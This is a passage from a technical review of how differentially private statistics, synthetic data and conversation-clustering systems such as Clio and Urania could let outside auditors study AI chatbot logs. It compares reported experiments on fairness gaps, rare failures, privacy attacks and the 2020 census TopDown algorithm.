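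The real gaps were fairly small, so the researchers also created versions with large gaps by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each gap from the real records, then counted how often estimates from more restricted data fell inside it.

Noisy confusion matrices worked well. A confusion matrix counts an algorithm's correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, and here the auditor received one for each racial group, with Laplace noise added to every count. With the full audit data and ε = 0.5 or 1, every estimate fell inside the interval. At ε = 0.05, between 63% and 99% did. These small sets of pre-specified counts can be enough for a legal case. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a childcare benefits fraud detection algorithm using only confusion matrices, and its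 analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

With only 1,000 New Yorkers and ε = 1, 20% of the estimates of the large gap fell inside the interval. The small sample probably caused most of that loss, since estimates from a noise-free sample of about 2,000 people fell inside the interval no more often.

Synthetic records did much worse. Zaccour and colleagues tested PrivBayes, a Bayesian-network method, at ε = 1 and ε = 5, along with three generators without privacy protection. When the real gap was large, almost no estimate from any generator fell inside the interval. In the PrivBayes data, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the real gap was small or large.

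Across both datasets and three measures of the gap, 9% of the PrivBayes estimates at ε = 1 fell inside the interval. Estimates from a random 3% of the real records, about 230 people in the parole data, fell inside it 22% of the time. Raising ε to 5 did not help PrivBayes, and the generators without privacy noise also failed, so noise cannot be the main cause of the failures.

### A more favourable verdict on similar results

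Yuan and Wang (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. They propose that an auditor receive the real records, make a synthetic copy, delete the originals, and use the copy to test any later algorithm. They generated their copies at ε = 1 with a marginal-based method that won a NIST competition in 2018.

They tested this on US census records (the Adult dataset, about 30,000 people), criminal records from an investigation of the COMPAS reoffending score (about 7,000) and a diabetes dataset (about 100,000). For each dataset, they compared six gaps between women and men in the real and synthetic data, averaging over 100 synthetic files. The average difference was below 0.1 in all five tests. They concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties with reasonable accuracy.

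But most of the large gaps nearly vanished. A random forest predicted high incomes for women and men at rates 19.3 percentage points apart on the real census records and 1.1 points apart on the synthetic records. For a nearest-neighbour model, the gap fell from 17.2 points to 0.5. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.4 points between 10,000 women and 20,000 men if the model predicted high incomes for a fifth of them.

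An average difference below 0.1 is a weak standard because many of the real gaps were small. An auditor who ignored the data and reported every gap as zero would have met it in four of the five tests:

| Data and model | Average error with synthetic data | Average error if every gap is reported as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 |
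| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.073 | 0.087 |
| Diabetes, random forest | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about what counts as success. In both, synthetic data hid most of the large disparities.

Some errors overstated disparities. Among people in the COMPAS data who reoffended, the gap between how often the model predicted reoffending for women and for men rose from 1.8 percentage points to 8.3. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, argue that incomplete data usually understate disparities, so auditors should take seriously any they find. The COMPAS result suggests that auditors should be more cautious about disparities found in synthetic data.

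The privacy guarantee in Yuan and Wang's experiment may also be weaker than stated. They use the whole privacy budget to measure tables of counts and none of it to choose which tables to measure. If that choice depends on the real records, as their description suggests, the ε = 1 guarantee does not cover the choice.

### How a gap can shrink without any noise

A marginal-based method counts records by the values in a few columns at a time, adds noise to the counts, finds an overall distribution that fits the noisy counts, and draws synthetic records from that distribution.

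Yuan and Wang measured every column by itself and some pairs of columns. To choose the pairs, their method calculates the mutual information between every two columns, which measures how much one column reveals about the other. It keeps the pairs with the highest mutual information that connect all the columns without forming a loop. With ten columns, it keeps nine of the 45 possible pairs.

In the fitted distribution, columns that were not measured together are related only through the columns that connect them. Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are in Spanish and half in English, and the chatbot refuses 10% of all requests. Health is the topic of 80% of the Spanish conversations and 40% of the English ones. The chatbot refuses health questions 10 percentage points more often than other questions, and Spanish speakers 8 points more often than English speakers.

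Language and topic are strongly related, and so are topic and refusal. The method keeps those two pairs and drops the weaker one, language and refusal. In the synthetic data, language can then affect refusals only through topic, so the gap between Spanish and English speakers is

(0.8 − 0.4) × 10 = 4 percentage points.

The gap in the synthetic table is half the real one, even though the counts were exact. Increasing ε would not recover the lost half, and each additional column between language and refusal would shrink the gap further.

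The algorithm's predictions did not exist when Yuan and Wang generated the synthetic data, so they ran the algorithm on the synthetic rows. Its predictions depended on combinations of columns that the generator had not measured together. They report that directly measuring sex and true outcome as a pair would have made the results more accurate. An AI developer has an easier task because its logs already contain the refusals and harm grades, so it can directly measure refusal and language as a pair.

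*PRISM* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds a marginal-based method around this idea. The developer names one outcome in advance, as with a pre-specified count. By default, 65% of the privacy budget goes to tables that combine this outcome with the most relevant columns, 20% to tables that keep the rest of the data plausible, and the remainder to choosing what to measure. A developer who named refusal as the outcome could preserve its relation to language while losing accuracy in relations that do not involve refusals. The paper evaluates predictions rather than gaps between groups, so its results do not show how well the synthetic data would preserve an audit finding.

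### Unusual patients in hospital data

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested whether synthetic data retain what an analyst can learn from an outlying record. They used Texas hospital records and picked five unusual patients, such as people with very high charges. They trained models to predict patients' risk of dying, with and without each unusual patient in the data, and measured how including that patient changed the predictions for five similar patients.

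When the models learned from 1,000 real records, adding one of the unusual patients lowered the chance of a correct prediction by at least 30 percentage points for four of the five similar patients. Adding another unusual patient raised it by 19 points for one similar patient. When the models learned from PrivBayes data at ε = 1, adding an unusual patient never changed the chance of a correct prediction by more than 6 points, and the 19-point improvement fell to 2 points.

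This finding applies to any method with the same guarantee, including a partition tree, because all such methods have to limit the influence of a single record. The experiment does not show what happens to a group of several hundred unusual patients, which differential privacy does not require a method to hide.

Stadler and colleagues also found large errors in simple averages. Average accommodation charges were between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real data but between $218,000 and $232,000 in data from a Bayesian network without privacy noise. The averages were too high because the researchers had set the range of possible charges without looking at the records. If the generator divides a range of zero to $10 million into 25 equal bins, nearly every real charge falls into the lowest bin, and synthetic charges drawn evenly from that bin average $200,000.

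Taking the range from the real records reduced the error in the average from $215,000 to $9,000, but it exposed the most unusual patients. The published software for PrivBayes and for PATE-GAN, a neural method, set the range this way automatically. At ε = 0.1, two of the five unusual patients had almost no protection from an attacker trying to learn whether they were in the data. Stadler and colleagues had to change both programs before the privacy guarantee held for most of the patients.

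Partition trees also need a range fixed in advance. Harm grades have one, but the cost of an agent run and its number of steps have no natural upper limit. Ten halvings would divide a $10 million cost range into cells about $10,000 wide. But if a tree has 20 rounds of splitting and divides ten attributes in turn, it halves each one only twice, which leaves cost cells $2.5 million wide. The developer could avoid most of the error from such wide cells by splitting cost on a logarithmic scale.

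### Published findings that survive

In *Epistemic Parity*, Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues (2022) asked whether social scientists would have reached the same conclusions with synthetic data. They took about 100 findings from eight published papers and turned most of them into simple comparisons, such as whether one group's average was higher than another's. They tested six private methods, four based on marginals or Bayesian networks and two on neural networks, with ε from 0.05 to 7.4. The best methods reproduced nearly all the findings from five of the papers.

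Changing ε made surprisingly little difference. Very small values hurt some methods, but even at large values the methods did not reproduce the most difficult findings. Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect that the relations a method models matter more than the amount of noise. The results of Zaccour and colleagues fit this explanation.

One of the eight papers was a fairness audit, which found that algorithms predicting mathematics scores tended to overestimate the scores of White and Asian students and underestimate those of Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Because the data had 57 columns, only the two neural methods could process it within the six-hour limit, and both reproduced all the findings.

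Rosenblatt and colleagues' results look much better than those of the other fairness audits, but their test was easier because it checked the direction of a difference, not its size or statistical significance. A gap that shrank from 19 points to 1 would pass if the same group still had the higher rate. Three findings were difficult for every method at every ε, and all three gave specific figures, such as an average of 12.53 years of schooling. Many audit claims also give specific figures, such as 0.07% of users showing signs of a crisis.

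Another paper that was difficult to reproduce compared men who had played high school football with men who had not. Its data covered only 1,762 people and had 27 columns that were weakly related to each other. Most of the methods in the experiment use mutual information to decide which columns to measure together, so they easily leave out weak relations.

Rare failures have the same problem. If four conversations in a million contain a severe failure, the mutual information between a yes/no failure marker and any other column is at most about 0.00005, even if all four are in the same language. In the earlier example, the method dropped the pair of language and refusal even though their mutual information was about 0.009.

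Because Rosenblatt and colleagues started from published findings, they also did not test how often someone who had only the synthetic data would find a relation that did not exist. An auditor searching for new kinds of failure would need to know this rate.

### Bins that follow the data

Recent work has improved how marginal-based methods handle numeric data. *Private Synthetic Data Generation for Continuous Data via Adaptive Binning and K-Means* (November 2026) uses the PrivMRF method in its tests, with at most 21 bins per column. It scores classifiers trained on the synthetic data with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

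On a dataset of dry beans with 16 numerical columns, the score at ε = 0.1 was 0.07 with bins of equal width and 0.87 with bins placed around privately estimated cluster centres. On a dataset with 12 classes of very different sizes, the same change raised the score from 0.17 to 0.53 at ε = 0.2. Fixed bins may therefore explain some of the poor results in earlier experiments, although these tests did not measure gaps between groups.

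Severe failures can still disappear, because the version with equally full bins replaces every value in a bin with the bin's noisy average. If the top bin holds 50,000 conversations with grades from 40 to 100 and an average of 47, every synthetic conversation in that bin gets a grade of about 47. An auditor would find no grades above 95, even if the real data contained some.

Rare categories can also disappear. The marginal-based pipeline in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses a noisy threshold to discover which categories occur in columns with no fixed list of values. A new failure label that appears in only three conversations would probably fall below such a threshold. The developer can avoid this loss by first agreeing with the auditor on a list of labels.

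### Hiding outliers more thoroughly

Another 2026 proposal deliberately reduces the influence of unusual records. Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, start from the observation that attacks succeed most often against outliers. Their method spends a tenth of the privacy budget on estimating how rare each record's values are. It gives records with a rarity score s above a threshold t a smaller weight,

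weight = e^(−γ(s − t)),

where the developer chooses γ. The method then multiplies each record's contribution by its weight before adding noise. The noise stays the same, so a record with a weight of 0.1 has about a tenth of the usual privacy loss in this stage.

The measured benefit was small. In simulated data with artificial outliers, attackers tried to tell whether one of the most unusual 10% of records had been in the data. At ε = 4, the method reduced their score from 0.760 to 0.728, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). Results improved modestly on a breast cancer dataset but not consistently on census and credit data.

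The loss could be much larger for an auditor. A very high harm grade is rare, so it raises a conversation's rarity score. If severe failures get a weight of 0.1, forty of them add only as much to the count as four would at full weight. The auditor would then need about ten times as many failures to detect them with the same confidence. An auditor who knew the average weight could scale the count back up, but that would multiply the noise by the same factor.

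Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the weight of outliers may make the data less accurate for minority groups, and recommend reporting accuracy for each group. Tran and colleagues had already described the same trade-off for heavy-tailed business data. An auditor who receives a synthetic file should therefore ask whether the developer weighted all records equally.

### Comparing marginals with partition trees

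None of the experiments above compares a partition tree with a marginal-based method on subgroup gaps or tail counts, but a calculation can show roughly how they would differ. Suppose a developer has a table of a million conversations with ten yes/no columns, including whether the conversation is in Spanish and whether the model refused, and releases synthetic data with ε = 1.

If a marginal-based method divides half its budget among nine pairs of columns, each pair's counts get Laplace noise of scale 18. If language and refusal are one of those pairs, the number of Spanish refusals has a typical error of about 25. If the method leaves that pair out, the error can be far larger. In the example with the 8-point gap, the synthetic refusal rate for Spanish speakers would be 12% instead of 14%, an error of 10,000 conversations.

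A partition tree that splits one column in each of ten rounds has 11 levels. If the privacy budget is divided evenly among the levels, each count has noise of scale 11 and a typical error of about 16. If the developer splits by language and refusal first, the Spanish refusals form a single cell, and their count has this same error. If those splits come last, the Spanish refusals are spread over 256 leaves, and the typical error of their sum is about 250 before the consistency step.

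With ten columns, a poor order of splits causes much less error than omitting a pair. But the tree's error grows quickly as columns are added. With twenty columns and the same two splits at the end, the error would be about 15,000.

With either method, the developer should directly measure the relations an auditor cares about most, by including those pairs of columns or by splitting on them near the root. Neither method is accurate enough for four severe failures, which still need a pre-specified count.

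### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Ordinary statistical software treats every row of a synthetic file as a real observation when it calculates confidence intervals. Suppose the real data and the synthetic file each include 10,000 Spanish conversations, and the refusal rate is 6%. The software would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.47 percentage points.

That interval allows only for the random drawing of the synthetic rows. It leaves out the privacy noise, as well as the chance variation in which conversations happened to be in the real data. If the number of refusals has Laplace noise of scale b, the variance of the synthetic refusal rate is about

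p(1 − p)/n + 2b²/n² + p(1 − p)/m,

where p is the underlying refusal rate, n the number of real Spanish conversations and m the number of synthetic ones. Ordinary software uses only the last term. With b = 18, the correct interval is about ±0.83 points, and the ordinary one contains the underlying rate only about 73% of the time instead of 95%.

Generating more rows makes this worse. With a million synthetic Spanish conversations, the ordinary interval shrinks to about ±0.05 points and contains the underlying rate only 11% of the time. The extra rows add no information about the real conversations. Rosenblatt and colleagues raise the same concern, because a trained generator can produce very large samples with little compute.

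A noise-aware analysis includes the missing terms. If the developer publishes the noise scale and explains how it produced the counts, the auditor can add those terms by hand for a simple rate. For a partition tree with a consistency step, simulation is easier because the errors in different cells depend on each other. The auditor treats the synthetic file as the real data, runs the whole private procedure on it several hundred times, and measures how much the result varies. This uses no privacy budget because the simulation never accesses the real records.

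Another approach is to work out which true counts are plausible given the published noisy ones, generate a synthetic file from each plausible set, and combine the results. Drawing several files from the same noisy counts is not enough, because they all share the same error. Rosenblatt and colleagues say that analysts can and should model privacy noise like any other source of error, but that current generators usually lack a formal description of the errors they introduce.

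These corrections widen the interval but do not move its centre. With half a million conversations in each language, a noise-aware interval for the gap in refusal rates would be less than half a percentage point wide. If the generator had not measured language and refusal together, that interval would be centred near 4 percentage points, while the real gap was 8.

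## Experiments on chatbot conversations

The tables in those experiments contain no text, so an auditor cannot use them to see what people and chatbots wrote to each other. To release something closer to the conversations, developers can either group similar conversations and publish a short description of each group, or generate artificial conversations. Researchers have tested the first approach on chatbot logs and the second mostly on other kinds of text. Both approaches preserve common topics much better than rare ones.

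### Clio, a system without a formal guarantee

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI developer Anthropic studies conversations with its chatbot Claude without having people read them. A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio converts the summaries to embeddings and groups them with k-means, a standard method that places a chosen number of centres among the data and assigns each point to the nearest one. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A language model then writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any description that contains private information.

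Clio identifies broad topics well. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio has also helped Anthropic find misuse that no single conversation would reveal, such as a network of automated accounts that generated spam for search engines. But a failure in only three conversations would not form a cluster large enough to publish.

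Clio has no differential privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues thought one would be hard to apply to such detailed descriptions and relied on testing instead. When they checked Clio's output for 5,000 conversations, they found no published cluster with private information. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *enabling independent research*, the company has let three outside institutions run studies with it.

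### How Urania adds differential privacy

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, developed a similar system at Google with a formal guarantee. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and a second model converts the summary to an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, using a budget of ε_c. Each conversation joins the cluster with the nearest centre, but the developer keeps these assignments secret.
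3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster, using a budget of ε_size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. In each remaining cluster, it samples some conversations, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the number of times each keyword was picked, using a budget of ε_hist, and keeps the most frequent ones.
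5. A language model writes a title and description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

The last step is post-processing. The model that writes the descriptions receives no conversations, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on whether the model follows instructions to omit private details.

Each conversation belongs to one cluster, so adding a conversation changes only one cluster's size and one cluster's keyword counts. The total budget is therefore

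ε = ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist,

with a small δ from the k-means step. In the experiments, building the keyword list from the conversations cost another 1. A developer can avoid this cost by building the list from public data.

Sampling within clusters could weaken Urania's privacy guarantee. If a cluster has more conversations than Urania samples, adding one can push another out of the sample, which can change up to ten keyword counts instead of five. The privacy proof does not account for this, so the keyword step could have a privacy loss of nearly 2ε_hist.

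The privacy unit is one conversation, so users with many conversations get much weaker protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues call user-level protection an open problem.

### A partition fitted to the data

Urania is a partition method, like the trees described earlier. Each centre defines a cell, which contains every embedding closer to that centre than to any other. For each cell, Urania releases a description based on noisy counts. Unlike a fixed tree, Urania fits its cells to the conversations, which makes it practical to use embeddings with hundreds of coordinates. However, finding the centres uses part of the privacy budget, and in the main experiments it always used the largest part.

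Fitting the cells to the data helps most where there are many conversations. If a million conversations are divided among 300 clusters, each contains about 3,300 on average. Four conversations with dangerous medical advice are too few to form their own cluster, so they join a large one, perhaps about medication. If Urania then samples 50 conversations from that cluster, there is a 94% chance that it picks none of the four.

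A more common failure might get its own cluster but still fall below the size threshold. The privacy proof holds for any threshold, so the developer could lower it for an audit, but a small cluster's description may be wrong. At ε_hist = 1, each keyword count has noise of scale 5, and the largest of 200 of these noise values is typically about 25. In a cluster of 20 failures, an unrelated keyword could easily rank above the correct one.

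Urania also cannot name a failure if the keyword list has no term for it. In one published example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. A version without privacy protection put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", but Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The list may not have included "Russian".

When Urania builds a word list from private conversations, it keeps only words whose noisy counts exceed a threshold, so rare words seldom get onto the list. If it considers up to five words per conversation, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a word has to appear in about 66 conversations to have a roughly even chance of selection. A word that appears in four has about a one-in-a-million chance. A language model then cuts the several thousand remaining words to about 200, with instructions to favour common words if necessary.

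Two changes could reduce these losses. Keywords chosen without looking at the conversations use no privacy budget, so the auditor could add terms such as "self-harm" or "stolen password" to the list. The developer could also run Urania separately on conversations that a grader has marked as severe, which would use no extra privacy budget because the two groups do not overlap. Severe failures would then have their own centres and keywords, although each type would still need several dozen cases to get a reliable description at ε_hist = 1.

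### Which topics Urania keeps

Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Clio's code is not public, so they built a simplified version of it without differential privacy and treated its output as correct. They measured how many of its topics Urania also found. The totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

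| ε for centres | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | No privacy noise | – | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even under the strictest setting, which the paper calls "high privacy", an attacker's certainty that a conversation is in the data could rise from 50% to 99.3%.

Topics disappeared faster than clusters. When the total fell from 17 to 14, the number of clusters fell by 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but the share of topics fell by more than a third. At a total of 5, only about 300 clusters remained. Liu, Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to private k-means, which placed some centres so far from the data that their clusters contained no conversations. They suspect that the algorithm systematically excluded certain types of conversation but could not determine which.

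Other scores barely changed. The average similarity between a Urania description and the closest one from the simplified Clio stayed between 0.73 and 0.77, and was highest at the strictest privacy setting. This score covers only the descriptions that Urania produced, so missing topics do not lower it. A language model comparing the two systems preferred Urania's descriptions 62–70% of the time. When the model graded each system's descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

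None of these measures covers rare or harmful conversations. The simplified Clio and Urania also leave out the language of a conversation and a score for concerning content, both of which Clio can record. In the first step, the model is prompted to ignore conversations that are not in English, although a Portuguese one appears among the published examples. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Urania would reveal a cluster of dangerous answers or a problem that affects only Spanish speakers.

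### What cluster descriptions can leak

An auditor might prefer Clio's more detailed output if the privacy risk were small. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured one such risk by planting unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. It then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. The descriptions exposed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96%). This rate does not apply directly to Clio, because Clio's descriptions are not meant to quote users.

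Publishing only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and removing text that looked like contact details or planted strings, stopped all the measured leaks. However, one of the filters was designed to recognise the planted strings, which makes this result less impressive. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests that they held a small share of the conversations. An auditor looking for unusual failures would want to see small clusters like these. Mehta did not test differential privacy.

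*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied a more determined attacker, who can add conversations to the data and read the published descriptions. Kairouz had also worked on Urania. The three researchers attacked their own copy of Clio. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection and one artificial medical conversation, and repeated this for 100 different medical conversations. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease.

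Guessing from those facts alone succeeded 22% of the time. With Clio's output, the strongest attack succeeded 39% of the time when Clio used Claude models, 42% with LLaMA, 44% with Gemma and 81% with Qwen. In a version where the attacker answered only when the descriptions gave clear evidence, every answer was correct for three of the four model families, and 98% were correct for Qwen.

More data made the attack harder. In a test with 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker named a disease for only 2% of the medical conversations, even when it knew five symptoms, but every answer was correct. In the smaller tests, Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score.

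According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. It also commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover the possibility that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could add conversations to the data.

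They then attacked Urania with its keywords set to a list of possible diseases, which is a worst case for privacy. Against Clio in the same test, all the attacker's confident answers were correct. Against Urania with ε = 25, between 15% and 51% were correct, depending on the models. With ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. The noise often caused Urania to output a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned.

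These budgets are much larger than those in Urania's main experiments, and the study did not test smaller ones. At ε = 25, the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, so the improvement shows only that the noise disrupted this particular attack.

The Urania paper's own leakage test is less informative. Each of its 200 runs used 100 artificial conversations, and in half of the runs one of those conversations was sensitive. The test measured how well an attacker could tell the two kinds of run apart. The score, AUC, is the probability that the attacker rates a run with the sensitive conversation higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 100 runs of each kind, each score could vary by about 0.04 by chance, so the difference could easily be luck.

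### Generating conversations for auditors to read

Private synthetic text could give an auditor whole artificial conversations instead of cluster descriptions, which summarize thousands of conversations in a few words. Ponomareva and colleagues describe three main ways to generate such text.

One way to make synthetic conversations is to fine-tune a language model on the real ones with differentially private training. At each training step, the software limits how much each example can contribute to the change in the model and adds noise to the combined change. The developer can then generate as many conversations as needed without using more of the privacy budget. If each training example starts with labels such as the topic and the harm grade, the developer can also ask the model for conversations with particular labels.

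With enough data and computing power, this method gives the best text of the three. But the privacy guarantee depends on what the developer counts as an example. If the training software splits a conversation into paragraphs and treats each one as a separate example, ε limits the privacy loss for a single paragraph, not for the whole conversation.

The second method, private prediction, leaves the model unchanged. The developer puts different real conversations into many separate prompts, each asking the model to write something similar. To choose each word or part of a word, the software privately combines the probabilities that the model calculates for every prompt. A phrase that appears in only one prompt has little influence. The privacy loss usually grows with the length of the text, because every choice uses private data. Early versions produced about a dozen examples and later ones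 produced thousands, still far fewer than a million conversations.

The third method, Private Evolution, needs only ordinary access to a language model. The model first writes a set of candidate texts without using the private data. For each real conversation, the software then gives a vote to the candidate with the most similar embedding. It adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the highest counts, and has the model write variations on them. The voting, selection and rewriting repeat for several rounds.

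Private Evolution is another partition method. Each candidate defines a cell of conversations that are closer to it than to any other candidate, and the noisy votes form a histogram over those cells. The method prunes by keeping only the candidates with the most votes. If ten rounds split a budget of ε = 1 equally and the software uses Laplace noise, each vote count has noise of scale 10, so four votes from severe failures would hardly affect which candidates it keeps.

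The method also depends on the first set of candidates. *MAPLE* (2026) explains that Private Evolution makes little progress when most of the private data are unlike anything the model is likely to write at first. Repeatedly rewriting a pizza review, for example, is unlikely to produce a review of a Japanese restaurant. The initial candidates could similarly lack examples of a new kind of chatbot failure if the model is unlikely to write them.

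Even convincing synthetic conversations cannot replace real ones as evidence of a failure's cause. The generator can draw on its original training to add plausible details that appear in no real conversation. An auditor who reads a synthetic conversation in which the chatbot misunderstands an instruction therefore cannot tell whether that misunderstanding ever happened. Poor writing in the synthetic text could also mislead an auditor, who might mistake it for a fault in the chatbot. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) examined the length, vocabulary and grammar of text from privately trained models and found that language quality declined.

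### How many records a fact needs

Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured how well specific information survives in private synthetic text in *ContinuousBench*. They used two collections of about 200,000 records each, one about invented creatures and one of recent news articles. They chose facts the language model could not have learned before, generated synthetic text by private fine-tuning, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on that text. They then asked this copy questions about the original records.

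The table shows how often a model with four billion parameters answered correctly. The facts in the first column each appear in about 200 records, those in the second in exactly one, and those in the third in at least 200.

| Training text | Creatures, about 200 records | Creatures, one record | News, at least 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 5.0% | 70.4% |
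| Synthetic, no privacy noise | 92.5% | 2.1% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 0.8% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Private fine-tuning lost the facts that appeared in only one record, as it should, but it also lost most of those that appeared in 200, even at ε = 100. At ε = 10, the model trained on synthetic news did worse than one with no extra training. On the news data, private synthetic text began to help only when about 600 records supported an answer. By comparison, a pre-specified count of 200 records would be almost exact at ε = 10.

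Private Evolution did no better. In a test with a smaller model and ε = 10, training on its synthetic data gave 0.2% correct answers about the creatures, compared with 1.0% without extra training. The candidates could not include facts that the model had not learned, and voting could not add them.

The synthetic text still looked fairly realistic. On the creature data, a measure of how closely the text's overall distribution matched the original fell only from 0.83 without privacy noise to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers fell from 92.5% to 3.9%. An auditor who judged the release by its style and mix of topics could therefore miss a severe loss of detail.

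Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that private training may make rare names and numbers especially hard to learn. The model assigns them low probability, so learning them requires large changes to the model, but private training limits how much any one example can change it. The question-answering model did only slightly better when the researchers privately trained it on the real records instead of on synthetic text, so generating synthetic text is not the only cause of the loss.

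The experiment measures what a model learns from synthetic text, which may differ from what an auditor could find by searching the text, and it does not involve chatbot failures. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that the synthetic text would preserve a description of a failure that occurs in a few dozen conversations.

### Uneven protection for unusual records

Losing rare information does not guarantee that the people it describes are well protected. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether an attacker could tell from synthetic text if a particular record was in the original data. The original data were clinical notes, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and European Union legislation. The synthetic text came from private fine-tuning, Private Evolution and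 a method that steers a language model with a noisy summary of the data.

Fine-tuning without differential privacy exposed many unusual records. On three of the four datasets, the best attack had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and identified 34–61% of the records used in fine-tuning, while wrongly flagging at most 5% of those not used. Differentially private fine-tuning with ε between 0.5 and 4 lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.65, and the attacks identified at most 18% of the records used.

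Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every ε they tested, but their figures probably overstate it because, for each setting, they tried 32 ways of scoring the evidence and reported the one that worked best in hindsight. At ε = 0.5, for example, one attack identified 16% of the records with a 5% false-alarm rate. The limit on power described earlier is 8%. This test replaces a record, so if the stated ε covers only adding or removing one, the limit rises to 14%. The result must be partly due to chance, unless the software gave a weaker guarantee than intended.

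In the fairest comparison of unusual and ordinary records, the researchers mixed both kinds and attacked them under identical conditions. With ε = 4 on the posts about drug side effects, the attack's AUC was 0.127 higher for unusual records than for ordinary ones (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24), though the attacker could not identify either kind with much confidence. Both kinds have the same worst-case guarantee, but the noise protected ordinary records more in practice. Conversations with rare failures are likely to be among the unusual records.

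With differential privacy, a tenth of the records typically accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, although each estimate rests on only a few dozen records. Sun and colleagues looked for warning signs such as length, unusual wording and similarity to other records, but none reliably predicted which records would leak. The most exposed records differed from one generator to another. A developer therefore cannot rely on removing risky conversations in advance and would have to test each synthetic release before giving it to an auditor.

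## Large private releases already made

Legislators, courts and social scientists already rely on differentially private data that they cannot check against the original records. The US Census Bureau used a partition tree to publish results of the 2020 census, Facebook gave researchers noisy counts of how links spread, and Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of births. These releases show how outsiders fare with such data when the results matter, though none of them concerns AI.

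### The census as a partition tree

The census determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, where states draw voting districts, and how the government distributes at least $675 billion a year. From 1990 to 2010, the Census Bureau protected respondents by swapping some households with similar ones in other places. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of redistricting, reports that Bureau staff reconstructed the 2010 responses of tens of millions of people and correctly identified them.

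*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement. For the redistricting data, each person's record gives their census block, one of eight types of housing, whether they are of voting age, whether they are Hispanic, and one of 63 combinations of races. That makes 2,016 possible combinations, or cells, in each block and almost 12 billion cells across the 5.9 million blocks where people could live. With about 331 million residents, at least 97% of the cells are empty.

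TopDown first adds noise to counts at six levels: the country, states, counties, tracts (typically about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. The counts at each level cover the total population, the number of people with each attribute, several combinations of attributes, and all 2,016 detailed cells. The noise values are whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, which produces very large errors less often than the Laplace-like noise the Bureau tried earlier.

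The algorithm then starts at the root, the whole country, and finds the non-negative counts closest to the noisy ones, giving more weight to the more accurate measurements. It rounds these counts to whole numbers, holds them fixed, and repeats the calculation for the states, whose counts must add up to the national ones, and so on down to the blocks. The output is a file of synthetic records, one per person. The Bureau needed individual records because TopDown had to feed an existing system that turns records into tables, as *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains.

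The Bureau adds no noise to state populations, the number of homes in each block, or the number and type of prisons, dormitories and similar buildings in each block, and it leaves these exact counts out of its privacy accounting.

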